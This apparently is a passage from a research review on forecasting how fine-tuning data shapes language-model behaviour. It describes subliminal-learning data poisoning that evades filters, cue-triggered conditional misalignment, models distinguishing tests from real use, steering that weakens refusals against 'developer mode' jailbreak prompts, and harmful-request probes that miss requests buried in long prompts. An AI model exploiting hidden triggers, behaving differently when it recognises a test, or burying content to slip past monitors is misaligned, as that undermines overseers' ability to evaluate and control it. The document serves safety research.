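Papers on these scores contradicted one another about which was best. To find out why, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran 715,000 comparisons of five scores in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* They changed one part of the experiment at a time and measured how well the new ranking of the scores agreed with the old one. An agreement of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

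| What changed | Choosing source data for image segmentation | Choosing an architecture for image classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of candidate models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An agreement of 0.23 means that a given pair of scores ranks in the same order on two target datasets only about 62 percent of the time. The score that was most often best also differed between segmentation and classification. LogME was best in 56 percent of the segmentation experiments and 17 percent of the classification experiments. For a variant of LEEP that replaces the old labels with clusters of activations, the figures were 4 percent and 73 percent.

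Agostinelli and colleagues also fixed the model and ranked 100 target tasks for it, which is closer to ranking deployment contexts. When the tasks had different numbers of classes, LogME's average rank correlation with the true accuracies was −0.78. The best score reached 0.90, but most of that apparent success came from differences in the number of classes, since counting the classes alone reached 0.87. When every task had the same number of classes, LogME's correlation rose to 0.46 and the best score's fell to 0.54.

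Later work has not fixed this. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores on eight medical datasets, using random subsets of different sizes. Small changes to the target data changed the rankings, and the scores agreed poorly with actual fine-tuning results.

### Predicting which features training will change

The newer scores for language models are meant to predict the effect of training itself. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They observed that the effect of fine-tuning is concentrated in a small fraction of these features. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 worked mathematics problems, 100 of the 28,672 features accounted for a quarter of the total change.

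To find such features before training, they let examples in the prompt stand in for fine-tuning:

1. Run the model on training problems, with and without two other worked problems placed ahead of them in the prompt.
2. Keep the 100 features that change most.
3. In each target domain, put five worked answers from that domain in the prompt and measure how much those 100 features change.

With hⱼ as the activity of feature j, the score for a domain is

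score = average over questions of Σ (hⱼ with examples − hⱼ without)²

where the sum runs over the 100 features. A simpler version skips the third step's examples and adds up the features' ordinary activity on the domain's questions.

Of the 100 features chosen this way, 57 were among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for a dataset about health. It was much lower when the researchers used raw activations instead of features.

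They then compared the score with the change in performance on domains of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 14 subjects. These are the Pearson correlations after training on mathematics:

| Model | Score from ordinary activity | Score from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

For Qwen, the version with examples also reached 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health.

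For Qwen, the similarity between the model's representations of the training data and of a target domain correlated at only 0.11 with the change in performance. The similarity between the model before and after training correlated at 0.61, but it can't be computed until training is done. The low correlation counts against predicting transfer from plain distance, though it comes from a single model and dataset, and the outcome was exam performance rather than a disposition.

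### Size without direction

The score doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. It is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and Zhang and colleagues compare it with the absolute size of each change. They explain that performance fell in nearly every domain, which left only the size to predict. But Qwen's performance rose by 1.5 percent in biology while it fell by 9.8 percent in engineering, and Gemma's rose by 1.4 percent in mathematics. If a developer trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, the score would indicate that refusal will change in Swahili, but not whether it will go up or down.

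The correlations are probably too high as well. Zhang and colleagues calculated them using only the domains where performance had changed most and least. If score and change followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, keeping only the top four and bottom four of 14 domains would raise it to about 0.6, and keeping only the top two and bottom two would raise it to nearly 0.7. Choosing domains this way also requires already knowing the results. Repeating the experiment three times gave almost the same correlations, but that doesn't test whether other domains would.

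How mathematical each subject is may be another simple explanation, like the class count. A language model labeled the 100 chosen features and classed 93 of them as mathematical. Engineering, chemistry and physics, which involve a lot of calculation, changed most in both Qwen and Llama. A rating of how mathematical each subject is would be a natural baseline, and it might predict the changes nearly as well.

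The score did have a practical use in one test. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law examples to the mathematics data, divided in proportion to the two subjects' scores, and used the original model's outputs as the answers. The trained model did about equally well in both subjects. Training raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 74.7 to 80.1 percent, compared with 81.3 percent when the extra examples were left out.

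### Adding the data's average activation to the model

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) predicts the dispositions a model will learn from its training data, including some that no reader would guess from the data. Its datasets rely on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from text that never mentions it. For example, a model with a system prompt telling it to love pandas continues lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists then starts to name the panda as its favorite animal. Keyword filters and GPT-4o both failed to spot the problem, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning.

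The method runs the untrained model on the training examples and averages the activations at the last token of each. It then adds this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

new activation = activation + α × average activation of the training data

The number α sets the strength, and the addition happens at every layer. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, where the behavior is naming the target as a favorite:

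| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but misses nearly all of the effect, and a developer with a limit of 25 percent would have gone ahead with the training. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was also much too low, at 23.2 percent when the true rate was 63.4 percent.

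For New York City, the forecast went up but the true rate fell sharply. Training on ordinary data, without the hidden preference, also lowered the rate to 0.8 percent. So the biased data may have favored New York slightly compared with ordinary data, while fine-tuning on either kind made the city much less common in the answers. An injected average can't capture an effect that comes from fine-tuning in general.

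The way Wang and colleagues chose α makes the New York error almost inevitable. They tried strengths from 0 to 8 and kept the one that, by their description, brings out the behavior most while the text stays coherent. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so this method can forecast a rise or no change, but never a fall. Choosing the largest effect also makes harmless data look riskier than it is. To offset this, they discard any forecast that differs from the original rate by less than a threshold, which varies by model and task.

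The choice of strength matters because the usable range is narrow. With an average over 32 Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.8 percent at a strength of 1, 21.4 percent at 2 and 3.2 percent at 3, where the model begins to produce nonsense. The number of examples mattered less, and even four were enough to forecast a rise.

The safety tests raise another doubt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions and counted how many of 200 adversarial prompts, such as requests to simulate a "developer mode", got an unsafe answer. The rate was 40.75 percent before training. For instructions that touch on safety topics, adding the data's average activation gave a forecast of 47.25 percent, but the rate after training was 41.85 percent. Subtracting the average instead also raised the rate, to as much as 48 percent. If the average represented what the model learns from the data, subtracting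 it should have made the model safer. Disturbing the activations in either direction seems to have weakened the model's refusals.

They also applied the method to secure and insecure code. They forecast rates of 45.05 percent for secure code and 44.85 percent for insecure code, and the true rates were 47.85 and 45.40 percent. The forecasts were close, but this was an easy case because the two datasets had nearly the same effect on this model.

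Speed is the method's clear advantage. On one A100 graphics processor it took these times:

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 2,519 s | 449 s |
| Qwen3-14B, New York City | 1,708 s | 459 s |
| Gemma-3-12B, panda | 7,371 s | 708 s |
| Gemma-3-12B, New York City | 5,643 s | 657 s |

This method saves only the work of training. It still requires generating and grading answers in every context, so it doesn't reduce the 120 million graded results in the earlier example. It is more useful for rejecting a bad dataset than for deciding which contexts to test.

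### Projecting the data onto a persona vector

An average activation mixes everything in the data, including topic, format and tone. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look only at the part related to a chosen trait. Their persona vector for flattery, for instance, is the model's average activation on flattering answers minus its average on answers without flattery. They use contrasting system prompts to produce the two kinds of answer.

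To score a dataset, they compare each training answer with the answer that the untrained model gives to the same prompt, and measure how far the difference points along the persona vector v, scaled to length 1:

projection difference = average of (activation on training answer − activation on own answer) · v

Suppose v is (0, 1), the training answers average (7, 5) and the model's own answers average (3, 2). The difference is (4, 3), and the score is 3. The 4, which might come from a new topic, doesn't affect the score because the first component of v is 0. Subtracting the model's own answers has the same purpose as the residual in the simple readout described earlier, because a model that already flatters as much as the training answers can learn little more flattery from them.

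Unlike a general distance, the score is unaffected by differences unrelated to the trait, but someone has to choose the trait first. A list of vectors for malice, flattery and made-up facts would not reveal a new fondness for Ronald Reagan. The score also gives one number per trait for the whole dataset, so it predicts what the model will learn but not the contexts where the behavior will appear.

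### Do prompting and steering imitate training?

The sparse-autoencoder score assumes that examples in the prompt change a model in roughly the way that training on them would. The injection method makes the same assumption about adding a vector to the activations (steering). Projection onto a persona vector relies less on this kind of assumption because it doesn't simulate training, but it still assumes that training will move the model in the direction in which the data differs from the model's own answers.

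The best evidence for the assumption, the overlap of 57 features out of 100, comes from supervised fine-tuning on worked answers. The assumption failed when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of showing the model what to write. The features they predicted from worked examples overlapped much less with the ones that changed, and the score correlated only weakly with performance. The correlation became strong again when they used the features that had actually changed, so the problem was in predicting those features rather than in relating them to domains.

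Emergent misalignment is a more worrying exception, because examples of insecure code in the prompt generally don't cause it. A forecast based on such a prompt would have missed the side effect the dataset is known for. In Li and colleagues' comparison, eight examples of evil answers in the prompt also didn't reproduce the decline with distance that followed fine-tuning.

Training a model to make the forecast may help. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on the results of fine-tuning on 50 kinds of bad advice. It then used examples in its prompt to predict how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning on new kinds of bad advice, and it did better than the same model without this training. A model with half a billion parameters failed at this. The training requires many fine-tuning runs, and bad advice is one of the easier kinds of data to generalize from.

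Someone who uses steering to forecast the effects of training data could mistake steering's own side effects for effects of the data. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and measured the effect on 67. Steering toward one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average. A single pattern, ranging from brief to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Adding a dataset's average activation could easily make a model's answers briefer or more elaborate, whatever other effects training on the dataset would have.

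Their results also count against predicting similar effects from similar directions. Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. In many cases, steering toward one behavior changed a second, but steering toward the second left the first unchanged or moved it the opposite way. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

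Ong and colleagues did better by using ordinary text to estimate how a change at one layer carries through to later layers, then reading the behaviors from those later layers. Their method predicted the right direction for 68 to 78 percent of the larger side effects it flagged. The size of the side effects depended mainly on which behavior they measured, regardless of which one they steered toward. Nadaf found a similar pattern with first-step gradients.

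### What a short trial run adds

A developer can avoid the question of imitation by training for a few minutes. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict a fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, from 14 facts about the dataset and 10 measurements from the first 100 training steps. The facts include the share of near-duplicates and how poorly a reference model predicts the text. The measurements include how steadily the loss falls and how consistent the gradients are. The researchers fitted the predictor on past fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 370 others.

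The forecast's typical error was 3.50 percentage points using the dataset alone, 3.38 using the trial run alone and 1.47 using both, so each apparently contains information that the other lacks. Extending the trial from 100 steps to 200 hardly improved the forecast and raised the average time from about 8 minutes to 12. If a developer wants only runs that will reach 55 percent accuracy, using the forecast to decide which ones to finish would save 58 percent of the computing and keep 94.5 percent of the successful runs.

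Those savings don't include the more than 1,300 complete runs used to build and test the predictor. The predictor also has to be refitted for each new model. The error was 5.02 points with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 3.75 points with 450 runs of the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B.

Whether a trial run is worthwhile depends on the task. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the error of a forecast after c training steps into a floor that no trial can lower and a part that shrinks as the trial gets longer:

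error ≈ floor + K × c^(−a)

Doubling the length of the trial halves the second part if a is 1, but reduces it by only 16 percent if a is 0.25. Classifying the sentiment of film reviews has a high a, so facts about the dataset are nearly enough on their own. Progress on school mathematics problems often stalls before it resumes, so a is low and a short trial can be misleading. When labels are very noisy, the floor is high, and neither better facts about the dataset nor a longer trial helps much.

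Both papers forecast overall performance on a task, not how a behavior varies between contexts. A developer could also use a trial run to forecast that variation, by stopping after 100 steps and measuring refusal in a few languages and tool settings. But that forecast would rest on measured behavior as well as on the training data.

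## When does the distance give the wrong answer?

Even with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.7, the distance ranks many contexts in the wrong order. Some of those errors are noise, but others have causes that a developer can look for. Activations can change for reasons unrelated to the behavior, which produces a false alarm, or barely change when the behavior does, which produces false reassurance. A relationship between activations and behavior that holds in one context may also not hold in another.

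### Activations that move while the behavior holds

A new context can change many activations that have little effect on the behavior. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, looked for such changes in image classifiers. They measured how far each test image's activations lay from the training average for its class. They then repeated the measurement after weighting each activation by its effect on the class score:

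contribution = activation × change in the class score per unit of that activation

In one comparison, nearly 40 percent of the correctly classified images had a large shift in activations but only a small shift in these contributions. A tester who relied on activations alone would have worried needlessly about all of them.

The weighting can reverse the order of the distances in the toy case. Suppose the refusal score has a sensitivity of 1 to the first activation and 0.1 to the second. The training centroid (4, 3) becomes (4, 0.3), tool use at (4, −3) becomes (4, −0.3) and Swahili at (0, 5) becomes (0, 0.5). The cosine distance for tool use falls from 0.72 to 0.01, while Swahili's rises from 0.40 to 0.93.

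The weighted distance isn't a ready replacement, though, because overall the two distances correlated about equally well with the classifiers' errors. It also uses each image's true class, which nobody knows in deployment. Using the true class makes part of its success automatic, because the contributions add up to roughly that class's score, which tends to be low when the classifier is wrong.

For a disposition, a developer could instead use the score for refusing, which requires no true label. But Deng and colleagues tested only image networks. Their method also depends on a clean training average. When they made 20 percent of the training labels wrong, the correlation for single images fell from 0.930 to 0.855.

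### Unfamiliar inputs and bad outcomes are different things

Several of the distances used on language models come from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to flag inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors can't do this reliably. A distance shows whether an input produces unusual activations in a particular network, but an input from a new source may produce ordinary ones.

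For example, a network trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required telling cats from dogs, so the dogs' activations overlapped with the cats'. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random new input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The distance would be falsely reassuring here, because it makes the dogs look familiar when the network can only give them a wrong label.

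Even when the activations contain the difference, irrelevant directions can hide it. Li, Lu and colleagues chose, in hindsight, the directions that best separated familiar images from new ones, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others. A developer might likewise need different directions for new languages than for new tools, and can't identify them from the training data alone.

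These problems shrink slowly as models get larger. On a difficult set of new images, even a very large vision model had more than 5 percent error that no distance measure could remove, because the activations overlapped.

Part of the critique matters less here, because predicting a behavior doesn't require detecting every new source of data. In one of its examples, a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar examples, detectors based on the model's confidence also accepted more than 95 percent of examples from SNLI, another dataset. The detectors failed, but SNLI poses the same task, so the model may still answer well.

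Training an image classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can conflict with keeping it accurate on altered versions of familiar images. In one experiment, this training reduced accuracy on the altered images by more than 10 percent.

### Rewording the same question

The main distance experiment on emergent misalignment compared prompts about different things. Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the question the same and changed only its wording. They took the eight questions from Betley and colleagues, added one or a few random tokens to the end in 200 different ways, and sampled 30 answers to each version from the fine-tuned models.

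The added tokens hardly affect a question's meaning, but they had a large effect on the answers. Average harmfulness varied by 52 to 74 points on the 100-point scale between versions of the same question, depending on the model. The researchers repeated the test with 100 paraphrases and compared three ways of predicting which versions would draw the most harmful answers. The numbers are Spearman correlations, and a useful distance should have a strongly negative one:

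| Model and training data | Change | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
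| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance was nearly useless for predicting transfer. The fine-tuned model's own misalignment direction worked well in only one case, while the fitted direction gave moderate to strong correlations in every case.

To fit that direction, the researchers used the 822 prompts from the main experiment, for which they already had a harmfulness score y from the fine-tuned model. For each prompt, they took the original model's activations x, averaged over its response, and subtracted the training centroid c. They then looked for the weights v that minimize

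average of (v·(x − c) − y)² + α‖v‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, the weights would fit noise, because each prompt has thousands of activations and there are only 822 prompts. The researchers chose α by testing on prompts left out of the fit. The forecast for a new prompt is v·(x − c).

The distance weights every direction away from the centroid equally, while v gives each direction its own weight, so v can distinguish between prompts that are equally far from the training data.

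To get this improvement, a developer would have to fine-tune the model and grade hundreds of its answers before making any forecast, and would also need the original model's response to each new prompt. Still, the fit carried over from a varied set of prompts to rewordings of eight other questions.

The choice of layer is still a problem. For Gemma trained on insecure code, the researchers used layer 20 in this experiment and layer 39 in the main one.

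Wording matters less for a whole context than for one prompt, because a context contains many differently worded prompts and much of the variation averages out. It doesn't average out if every prompt shares some wording, for instance when a deployer's template adds the same closing line to each message. Two deployments on the same topic could then behave differently even though their distances from the training data are almost equal.

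### A small cue in the prompt

The random tokens had no connection with the training data. A more systematic problem arises when a model learns to behave badly only in the presence of a particular cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions the models looked almost clean, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. When the system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code examples, misalignment was common. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

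| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | With format cue, 20% insecure code | With format cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Even after further training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples, the models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues.

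Dubiński and colleagues also tested the educational version of the insecure code, which had caused little misalignment in GPT-4o. They found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts. The GPT-4o result had supported the idea that a model learns a persona from the intent behind its examples, but that result may have depended partly on the test questions.

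In one sense these results support using distance, since the prompts that produced misaligned answers were the ones that resembled the harmful data. But it is hard to decide what to measure distance from. Suppose a training set has 95 chat examples at (5, 0) and five insecure-code examples at (0, 5), so its centroid is (4.75, 0.25). A plain question is at (5, 0), and the same question in a code-like format is at (4, 3).

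| Question | Distance from the whole training set | Distance from the code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| With code-like format | 0.17 | 0.40 |

A developer worried about misalignment would expect it most on the prompts closest to the training data. If they measured distance from the centroid of all the training data, they would wrongly pick the plain question. Distance from the code examples alone ranks the prompts correctly, but the developer has to know that those examples are the harmful ones.

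Real training data can be sliced in a huge number of ways, and a cue can be very small. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were harmful only if they involved fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a test message that mentioned boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead. They did not measure activations, but two messages that differ by one word are probably close together by most general distances.

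### Test prompts as a stand-in for real ones

Test prompts may look like tests, which is a cue of its own. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that tests and real use produce different activations in models, although nobody trained the models to tell them apart. It also suggests that models may easily recognize current deception tests as artificial.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In every model, position along this direction separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Chats and test questions differ in topic and style, which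 may account for some of the separation, but random directions separated them less well.

A grading model found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. A prompt's position along the direction was also only weakly correlated with whether the answer mentioned a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for random directions. A developer therefore can't rule out the problem by reading the answers.

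It is less clear how much this recognition changes behavior. When Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the activations of four models, the models became more likely to mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar signal in 35 open-weight models, but reports that adding it at a single layer barely changed behavior in the three models where this was tried.

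A model's activations may reflect whether it recognizes a prompt as a test. If the model behaves the same in tests and real use, this signal only adds irrelevant distance between test prompts and real ones. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the distance can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a developer measures refusal on English test questions, then compares their activations with those of Swahili test questions to predict whether the model will also refuse in Swahili. Both sets look like tests, so the distance between them doesn't include the change from testing to real use.

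Recording activations on real Swahili messages would include that change. However, the developer uses calibration contexts to convert the distance into a refusal rate, and the refusal rates for those contexts would still come from tests. Choosing another layer may not help either. In the 35 models, the signal was typically strongest just before the middle of the network, and Zhao and colleagues also used the middle layers to forecast spread across system prompts.

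### The same information in a different place

Forecasts that use a line or a direction fitted in some contexts assume that the relationship stays the same elsewhere. Probes, the small classifiers that read activations, provide a direct test of this assumption. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* trained more than 2,000 of them to predict how good a model's answers are, and moved the training data further and further from the test data. These results are for a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 is chance:

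| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The information was still in the activations after the shift, because probes trained on each dataset separately could still detect it. But the relationship between the activations and good answers had changed. A last-layer probe trained on several datasets from other tasks scored −0.14 on short answers, which is worse than chance, so it tended slightly to rate worse answers higher.

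The decline depends partly on the grading method. When a language model graded the answers, the middle-layer probe kept 66 percent of its score on short answers after training on one dataset from a different task, compared with 51 percent under the paper's main grading method. For long answers, the score still fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

Length can cause a similar failure even when the signal doesn't change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe, which averages over all tokens, missed about one in seven harmful requests in short prompts but nearly all in very long ones. The long prompts had up to about a million tokens, most of them harmless code. A request of 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up 0.01 percent of the average.

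A distance based on the average activation over all tokens has the same weakness. A harmful request in a long prompt would hardly change that average, so a context full of such prompts could look the same as a harmless one.

Kramár and colleagues got better results when the probe responded to the strongest tokens or the strongest short stretch of text. But such a probe has more chances to be wrong on longer prompts, and some versions flagged a large share of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much.

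### Comparing only what drives the answer

Most of these failures happen because a general distance gives weight to activations the behavior doesn't depend on. A natural response is to find the part of the activations that produces the behavior and ignore the rest. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* to predict whether an answer is correct.

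One of their tasks asks whether an item costs between two amounts. To answer, a model can check whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. The method has three steps:

1. On ordinary prompts, find the part of the activations that carries one of these intermediate results. Copying that part from one prompt into another should change the second answer in the way the calculation predicts.
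2. For a new prompt, copy the same part into several ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Check whether the resulting answers fit the answer the model gave to the new prompt. The more often they fit, the more likely the method considers that answer to be correct.

The reasoning is that a model that still computes the intermediate result in the usual way is probably still solving the task properly. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways. The same steps could still produce the right answers after either change. The table shows one change per task. The scores are AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the answer probability and simulation columns use the best version of each method.

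| Task | Change to the prompts | Answer probability | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds | Different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out who receives an object | Different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Added distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
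| Following an instruction | Rephrased template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. On the price task, the ordinary probe scored higher than the simulation with the original prompts, at 0.955, but fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. Many features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did after the change, and those few tended to be the ones that affected the answer.

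The method requires a lot of prior knowledge, because someone has to propose how the model solves the task and build pairs of prompts to locate each intermediate result. On the exam questions, where Huang and colleagues could use only the multiple-choice format, the method's advantage was small.

The simulation also takes more computation than answering the question, because the model has to run once for every ordinary prompt that receives the copied activations. It can still save people the work of labeling answers as right or wrong. Reading the intermediate result with a small classifier takes less computation but was usually less accurate.

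A developer who wants to forecast refusal has less to gain, since measuring refusal requires no right answers. But the same idea could help explain a refusal rate. The developer could find the part of the activations that marks an English request as dangerous, copy its contents from a dangerous Swahili request into a harmless English one, and see whether the model refuses. If it doesn't refuse, it may not be detecting the danger in Swahili. Huang and colleagues did not test dispositions such as refusal.

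### Predictive patterns that are not causes

Restricting the comparison to causes may also discard useful evidence. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network that most language models use, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. A model could check that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or that they are properly nested. The researchers used strings such as ")(", which passes the first check but fails the second, to find out which rule each model had learned.

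All the models classified familiar strings almost perfectly, so their answers there could not show which rule each had learned. But their attention patterns on those strings often predicted it. Some models had attention heads that treated a position differently if closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings.

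The researchers then disabled this pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one of the two types of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if those heads help to carry it out. Models with the other type became better at it, so those heads had interfered with the rule, even though they were just as good a sign that a model followed it.

Causal tests on familiar data also poorly predicted the results on unfamiliar data. Disabling the pattern reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects correlated at just 0.24. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A few one-layer models judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, a shortcut they did not use on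 familiar strings.

The same could happen with refusal. A developer might disable a component, see no effect on English prompts and leave it out of the comparison, although refusal in Swahili depends on it. Including patterns that merely predict the behavior would avoid this mistake, but they are hard to find because a developer usually has only one model and doesn't yet know how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had 270 models whose behavior on such inputs they could check.

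## Do forecasts from measured behavior do better?

Activations can mislead because they contain a lot of information unrelated to the behavior. A developer can avoid this problem by forecasting from measured behavior, such as how often the model shows a trait on another topic, how it responds to old conversations with real users, or how it scores on other tests. Some of these forecasts are accurate, but most need data from the context being forecast, such as other models' results there. Those data don't exist for a context that nobody has tested or used.

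### From one topic to another along a line

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some runs trained a model to give dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others trained it to sycophantically agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. They measured how often each model showed the behavior on its training topic and on other topics, such as cooking or home repairs. Models that showed the behavior more often on one topic also showed it more often on the other, and the relationship between the two rates was nearly linear after both were converted to probits. Agreement-on-the-line uses the same conversion to estimate classifiers' accuracy.

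A probit is a rate's position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about 2 for 98 percent. Converting rates to probits stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so a rise from 88 to 98 percent counts for more than three times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. A rate of zero has no finite probit, so when k of n answers show the behavior, Mukherjee and colleagues use (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) as the rate, which turns zero out of 256 into 0.2 percent.

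The forecast is then

probit(rate on the new topic) = a + b × probit(rate on the training topic)

For medical advice and home repairs, the slope b was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the grader. Suppose b is 0.6, the intercept a is −0.2 (an invented value), and a newly trained model gives unsafe answers to 84 percent of medical questions, which is a probit of 0.99. The forecast probit for home repairs is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.39, or about 65 percent unsafe answers. If weaker training had left the medical rate at 50 percent, the forecast would be 42 percent.

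Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularization mostly didn't change the relationship between how strong the behavior was on the training topic and how much it spread to other topics. These changes reduced the spread only by weakening the behavior on the training topic too.

The line did change depending on which layers the researchers trained. For medical advice and home repairs, its slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They also compared pairs of runs with nearly the same rate of unsafe answers on the training topic. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate on other topics by a median of only 2 percentage points. Among pairs that gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the training topic, the median reduction was 28 points. Sycophancy, however, spread almost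 completely to the other topics whichever layers the researchers trained.

A distance measured before training couldn't have predicted that 28-point difference, because the original model's activations are the same whichever layers the developer later trains.

### Does the line hold for a new model?

Mukherjee and colleagues report 14 lines fitted to all five models together, each explaining at least 90 percent of the variation on the probit scale (R² ≥ 0.9). The fits are this close partly because the experiment used learning rates that differed by up to a factor of a million, so some models learned almost nothing and others gave unsafe answers nearly every time. Over such a wide range, almost any steady relationship between two topics produces a high R².

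A developer needs the line to work for a model that was not used to fit it. To test this, the researchers fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth model's results. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. R² was negative in seven of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, meaning the line's predictions were less accurate than using the fifth model's own average for every prediction.

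The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors. When the true rate is near 50 percent, grading about 25 sampled answers gives a similar error. So the line is useful mainly when even a small test is expensive or a developer has many models to check.

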